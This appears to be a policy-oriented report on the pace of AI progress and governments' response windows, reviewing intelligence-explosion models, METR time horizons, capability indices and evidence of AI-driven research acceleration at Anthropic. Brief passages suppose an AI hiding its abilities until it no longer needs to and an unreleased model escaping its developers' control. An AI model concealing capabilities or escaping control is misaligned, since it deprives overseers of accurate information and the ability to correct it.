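Researchers often debate whether the return exceeds one, but a government should care just as much about how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes six months and the return is 1.07, progress "explodes" in the mathematical sense, but only after eleven years. Eth and Davidson expect companies to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so the first doubling might take one month instead. Ten doublings would then take under fifteen months even with a return of 0.9, so the window could close without any explosion.

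These doublings are in efficiency, which may not be enough on its own. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes how much research AI can supply on the tasks it has mastered from the share of tasks it can do at all. He argues that many weak researchers cannot always replace a strong one. By his formulas, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Mastering more tasks is not enough either. If the available chips supply the work of nine times as many researchers as a company employs, its output cannot exceed ten times the original level, however many tasks AI can do.

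An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. From data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (uncertainty range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% is best read as a sign that nobody has measured that rate well. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

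A different calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the strengths of the links in the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on a capability index, a single score computed from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and that figure has been rising. This result and Tadepalli's could both be right, because this one describes the loop today and Tadepalli's concerns where current trends lead in the long run.

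Cunningham and colleagues add two qualifications that affect how long governments would have to respond. Acceleration can start and then stop when some input runs short, so a government might see a burst of progress followed by a pause. AI might also improve rapidly at the narrow skill of making algorithms more efficient, but more slowly at the broader work that affects the rest of the world. In that case, an acceleration inside a laboratory would take longer to affect the outside world than the software models imply.

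### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how serious this problem is, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its main model, research labor and computing power substitute well for each other, so extra automated researchers could make up for a lack of machines. An alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, labor and computing power are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve little without extra machines. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires full-scale experiments.

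Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of computing power would slow progress but doubt that it would prevent an explosion. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. This argument is weaker if the most valuable ideas prove useful only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with James Tillman and Davidson, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An automated researcher with little computing power for experiments might have tested it and discarded it.

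Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train and its successor has to wait for it. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. Even if training runs couldn't be shortened below some minimum, the window might be only modestly longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, but none can take less than two months. Ten doublings then take about 30 months, instead of 27 without the minimum. The minimum matters much more over twenty doublings, which take about 50 months instead of 30.

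Bottlenecks also affect how easily governments can see a takeoff. New chip factories, power stations and data centres take time to build and are hard to hide, so outsiders could track a takeoff that depended on them by counting them. Forethought describes a software explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories, and notes that AI companies hold the data that could settle the question. If the optimists about software are right, officials would notice the takeoff later and have less time to respond.

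### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario with a more detailed three-stage simulation.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the group extrapolates the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and adjusts for changes in computing power, staff numbers and AI's contribution to research. The second stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do all AI research and makes human researchers obsolete. Progress in this stage depends on research taste, the ability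 to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Taste matters so much in the model because experiments need scarce computing power. Once AI writes all the code, faster coding helps less and less, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment. AI with better taste makes faster progress, which further improves its taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. The AI Futures Project expresses the balance between these two effects as *r*, the time it takes to double the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, divided by the time the previous doubling took.

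In the calculations for *AI 2027*, *r* was about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, the whole series of doublings would fit into 20 months. The newer model's median *r* is 1.2, so if taste were the only driver, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing computing power still made some takeoffs short. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

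The group acknowledges that only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are guesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and Kokotajlo thought it could be anything from a month to a century. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had called such weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and had begun to use AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

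The forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

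A larger shift came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

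The group checked this with several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's record of which tasks it had automated gave late 2027. Programmers' reports of how much AI speeds them up pointed to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement among these dates counts for less because most of the methods extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress and several rely on one company's figures.

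Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. AI might become superhuman at designing AI and still need data from medicine, business or politics before it could outperform experts there, and collecting that data may take a long time. METR's findings are not evidence about how quickly AI could move from AI research to those fields. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. His first point is a strong objection to the 2028 figure. It is less reassuring for a government that considers AI dangerous once it can do all AI research, because he disputes that development least.

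The group's record is a reason for caution, because its forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, later revised to about 75%. By November 2026, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, he and all his colleagues thought 2027 likely. A ministry that had planned a three-year legislative programme around the August forecast would have had to start again within three months.

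### Decisions at human speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could drive a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, while human thinking and institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate what this would mean for decision-makers, they imagine the hundred years after 1925 compressed into ten. The Manhattan Project would then take about three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days.

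The same compression applies to legislation. If progress ran at ten times its usual speed, a rule that took three years to come into force would take effect after thirty years' worth of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could help people reason and negotiate faster, but they expect some decisions to arrive too early for such help, so they recommend preparing for those in advance. In the response window, this increases *F*, the head start, rather than shortening *L*.

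Economists have also asked how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology while it is still learning about the harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might also cause a disaster, after which some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe, so the best course in their model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains in productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, whereas competing firms would adopt it faster.

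If society needs two years to learn whether a technology is safe, a technology whose power doubles every year will be four times as powerful by then. One whose power doubles every four months will be 64 times as powerful, and a disaster at that point would be sixteen times as bad as in the first case.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell take a more favourable view of speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), arguing that acceleration can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if it raises the risk in the short run. If each level of technology carries some risk per year, a society that passes through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long exposed to them. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. They recognise exceptions when policy fails or when acceleration itself creates danger.

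Both models depend on how quickly policy can respond. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, a planner can adjust the pace of adoption whenever new evidence comes in. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the favourable result relies on policy keeping up with technology. Both results are weaker if regulation takes a fixed time to put in place. Suppose three new dangers appear, and each takes three years to regulate from the time it appears. Faster progress does not shorten the exposure to any of them, but it makes a government face all three at once, with the same staff, instead of one after another.

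## Tests of released AI models: how smooth and how fast progress has been

Forecasters who build growth models must start from a measured doubling time, and many take it from METR's tests of released AI models. These tests also show whether each new model was near the earlier trend or far above it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses AI ability in human working time, a unit that anyone can understand.

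*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how this worked for the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories, and a computer scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task in total. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives unusually long attempts less weight. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, it used an expert's estimate.

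Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times without help. METR ignores how long the model takes and records only whether it succeeds. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A higher *α* means a more capable model, and a higher *β* means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

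A model with a horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.6 would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. An employer who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time could give it tasks of up to about 48 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

METR fits these curves without using release dates and plots the horizons against the dates only afterwards, so its method does not assume the exponential growth that METR observed. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not dispute that growth.

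### From seven months to under four

The doubling time of seven months comes from Kwa and colleagues, whose data began in 2019. Later models improved faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) then enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the enlarged set, the doubling time for models released since 2024 is about four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added even longer tasks and found a doubling time of 3.6 months.

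The table shows the time each figure implies between AI that can do a day's work (eight hours) and AI that can do a year's work (2,000 hours), a gap of about eight doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From a day's work to a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 56 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 32 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 29 months |

A government that planned around the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have expected to have two years more than it would have under the four-month trend. The latest revision shortens the time available by only another three months.

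METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two engineers would put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3.

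An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. With a four-month doubling time, even a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by less than five months. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR's stronger engineers did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR measured.

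Estimates for individual models have become very uncertain because the best models now complete most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If a government had set its warning level at 12 hours, AI might have been five months short of it that February or ten months past it. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when few tasks remain that the models can't complete. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

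*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results. All four match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. An official can therefore rely on the measured doubling time as a description of recent years, but needs some further reason to expect it to stay the same.

### Tasks that need judgment

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's original tasks. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes a long time to see, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

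The November update included some work of this kind. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

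This is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. The fast trend on checkable tasks may apply almost directly to breaking into computer systems, because an attack either works or fails. But AI that runs a whole research programme has to choose good questions, which is harder to check, so the trend could make that danger look closer than it is.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is large even in ordinary technical work. He compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail those on the tests by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but would grow at the same rate. However,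 Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. If that continues, the doubling time for messy work is longer than METR's, and the response window is longer for any danger that depends on such work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critical essay on such measures, explains the equation behind it:

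score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the model's capability and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α_b* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

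Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, but the method can still compare two models with few benchmarks in common, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 154. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so GPT-5's 19% higher score does not mean it is 19% more capable than GPT-4.

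Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Progress sped up, and gains that would have taken two years at the old rate took less than thirteen months. This did not require any single model to leap ahead. The smooth acceleration still made forecasts based on the old trend as wrong as a large jump would have.

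Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests themselves. Many new benchmarks have appeared since 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. They also separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier benchmarks, and the calculation might turn some of that sharpness into apparent progress. METR's data could have a similar flaw, because its short and long tasks come from different collections, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move from one to the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but both accelerations might come partly from the tests, so they corroborate each other less than they seem to.

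### Claude Mythos Preview

Until 2026, new models mostly stayed close to the trend. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's without producing a very large jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, was harder to fit into this pattern.

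Anthropic calculates its own version of the capability index, which includes internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on Mythos Preview, estimates from the company's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year. At that rate, the eight-point gain would have taken about six months, but it took two.

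The article's larger figure comes from slopes that Anthropic published. If the trend breaks at Opus 4.6, growth rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. If it breaks one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rises only 1.86-fold, and a slope that depends so much on where the break is placed is a poor basis for a forecast.

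METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours two months earlier, so a four-month doubling time would predict about 17 hours. The article converted the index scores into a horizon of 87 hours, almost three doublings above Opus 4.6. METR's figure is a lower bound, so it is consistent with both progress on trend and a jump of that size.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which returned to the earlier trend line. One explanation is that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of larger models and got a one-off boost from its size. Anthropic instead credited human research, but it withheld the details and did not know whether the steeper trend would last. One writer thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

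Later data complicate that reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes index scores for unreleased models, which also point to acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong writer redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a substantial jump at Mythos Preview fits well if growth was also 1.63 times as fast afterwards as before.

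Mythos Preview was a modest jump on Anthropic's index, bringing the frontier forward by four to seven months. A government with two years to respond would have lost between a sixth and a little over a quarter of that time. A law that took three years to pass would have been late even without the jump. Opus 4.7's return to the trend line would not have restored the lost time, because the most capable model in existence determines when AI reaches a danger level.

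### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps in nearly forty historical technology trends, including ship size, building height and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. AI Impacts also found 53 events that were smaller or less clear-cut.

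Large jumps do happen, but ten is few for trends that mostly run for many decades or centuries. The true rate is probably even lower than this suggests, because AI Impacts found many of its cases by asking people where they suspected a jump.

Counting in years makes jumps in a fast-moving field look small. Mythos Preview barely counts as a jump by this measure, since it saved months rather than decades. But at four months per doubling, eight months of progress is a fourfold advance, which would take twenty years in a technology that doubles once a decade. The historical record is therefore a better guide to how often developers surprise everyone than to how much capability a surprise in AI might add.

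### Smooth by which measure?

Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look gradual in hindsight to someone who knows what to plot, but he denies that it has to look gradual at the time or on the measures people care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark in the year the AI's IQ rises from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it rises from 66 to 200.

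Arithmetic alone can produce this effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show small improvements, while a test of whole tasks would show AI going from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

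Yudkowsky adds two reasons why outsiders might miss a gradual rise in AI capabilities. Regulators may keep moderately capable AI off the market, as they have done with self-driving cars, so its effects wouldn't be visible. A sufficiently capable AI might also hide what it can do until it no longer needs to.

Christiano answers, as he does to the chimpanzee analogy, that progress is smooth in whatever developers are trying to improve, and that AI companies work hard on usefulness. This is a good reason to expect usefulness to improve smoothly, but it also suggests that abilities nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, and a dangerous ability may be one of them. A government that watched only commercial performance could see a smooth trend and still be surprised by such an ability.

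Lewis's more basic objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without equal units, an observer can't say whether progress is smooth, fast or accelerating. A good test can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same gain in capability, AI would have improved more in the ten weeks between those two models than in its whole previous history. Lewis also plots the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. This turns the exponential curve into two nearly straight lines, with a bend in 2024, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed. He suggests that time horizons grow exponentially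 because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty.

Taking logarithms does not fully solve this. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's curve can also behave strangely. When Lewis altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, the model's time horizon fell by about a quarter, because a single slope has to fit both short and long tasks.

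The distance between two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the benchmark scores about equally well. Lewis grants that using the line instead would leave the broad trend much the same, but it could change the gap between two neighbouring models, which has to be measured to detect a jump. Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, has precise units, but there is no known way to convert it into a measure of ability.

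One defence of time horizons is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis finds this reasonable but notes that time horizons have tracked actual productivity only loosely. He considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already know why they matter. Their drawback for a government, as Kokotajlo pointed out, is that they may change only after the danger has arrived.

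### Dates need no scale

Stretching a scale changes the shape of a curve but not the date on which it crosses a given point. If one model first passes a test in March and another first passes a harder test in November, the two events are eight months apart on any scale that orders them correctly. The response window is this kind of interval, so Lewis's objection doesn't affect it.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Opus 4.5, released 32 months later in November 2025, had one of about five hours. The gap between them is about six doublings on METR's scale and 24 points on Epoch AI's. A government that had chosen those two ability levels as its warning and danger levels would have had 32 months to act, whichever scale it used and whether or not progress between them was smooth.

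These dates describe only the past. To forecast the next one, an official still needs a trend, which requires a scale. The tests also have to include tasks that current models fail, or nobody can tell when AI reaches the next level. A developer may have an ability in-house months before releasing it publicly.

Lewis recommends breaking broad questions about AI into specific ones. To judge the risk of cyberattacks, for example, a government could track reported incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered software flaws and tests of hacking ability. The ability it chooses to track can greatly affect when it acts. An agency that planned to act once AI could complete a five-hour software task would have started work in November 2025, while one waiting for AI to design an evaluation that METR's researchers found useful would still have been waiting a year later.

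## Evidence from inside AI companies: whether progress is speeding up

An AI company can use a model for months before outsiders test it, and only the company has the records that might show whether its models are speeding up its own research. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published some of this information, and Anthropic let an outside group examine much more. The findings differ, partly because the companies measured different things.

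### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

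*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

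Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. This judgement rests partly on the redacted evidence, so outsiders can examine only the benchmark results behind it.

Those results come from Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

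The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The difference between the estimates affects how much time lawmakers have to act. Progress that would have taken 24 months at the old rate takes about 17 months at 1.4 times that rate and under 13 at 1.9 times.

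### What released models leave out

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that its progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He calls that a valid reading of the public data alone, but the internal models' scores continue along the steeper line, and including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models.

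The internal models are still consistent with dprkay's combination of a jump and faster growth. He suspects that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. If so, the trend has steepened more than once and might steepen again.

A regulator who sees only released models could badly misjudge how long it has to respond. Before the acceleration, Anthropic's models gained 15 to 16 index points a year, and on dprkay's reading of the graph they now gain about 29. Suppose the danger level is 30 points above the best released model. A regulator who believes there was only a single jump would expect progress to continue at the old rate, which leaves about 23 months. At the new rate there are just over 12, and if the company is already using a model three months ahead of its released ones, there are only about nine. A rule that takes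 18 months to enforce would then arrive almost nine months late, although the regulator would have expected five months to spare.

How much unreleased models matter depends on the danger. Criminals who rent an AI model can misuse it only after its release, so a regulator concerned with them needs to watch only releases. But thieves could steal an unreleased model, and it could escape its developers' control while they use it for research.

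Public scores would show which reading was right, but slowly. After a jump, the old and new growth rates differ by little more than one index point a month. After about six weeks, the two readings would differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, the same gap dprkay found between pairs of models that he takes to be versions of the same model. After six months, they would differ by seven points.

Even well-informed outsiders underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

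### Anthropic's own warning level

Anthropic has set itself a threshold that works much like a warning level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that for a model to cross it, overall progress must be twice as fast, or expected to become twice as fast, as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

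In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

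In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

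Almost four months passed between 15 July and METR's publication. With a doubling time of four months, a government that used this threshold as its warning level would have heard of the dispute nearly a full doubling late. The disputed difference, between 1.97 and 2, is also far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. Officials who use such a threshold would do better to start work when a company is plausibly near it.

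### From faster researchers to faster progress

Other figures from Anthropic are much higher than two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the median estimate from 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, staff in informal Slack polls put their speed-up at about twelve times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

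Cotra explains how a speed-up of this size could produce only a doubling of overall progress. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used to train a model. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it has to improve three times as fast, because the average of three and one is two. If software accounts for two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

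Cotra also allows for the limited computing power available for experiments. She assumes that it matters as much as labour, using a standard economic formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of software progress requires researchers to work nine times as fast.

The table shows the reverse calculation, from how much faster researchers work to how much faster capability improves. It includes an estimate by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, who concludes from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree.

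| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software | Speed-up of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kwa's lower limit) | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times (staff poll, March) | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 12 times (Slack polls, October) | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

The March poll fits dprkay's guess of 1.5 for much of 2026, and the October polls imply slightly more than METR's estimate. Some shortfall is to be expected, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks researchers now have to work perhaps ten times as fast to keep progress at twice its old rate.

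This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic expected the true speed-up in March to be somewhat lower than its staff reported, and warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

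Anthropic's tests give a better idea of which parts of research AI has taken over. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Choosing what to study is harder to automate. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so this does not show that Claude has better judgement overall.

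METR found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. The second finding is especially hard to check because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

### Other causes of Anthropic's acceleration

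METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree on how much AI contributes. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

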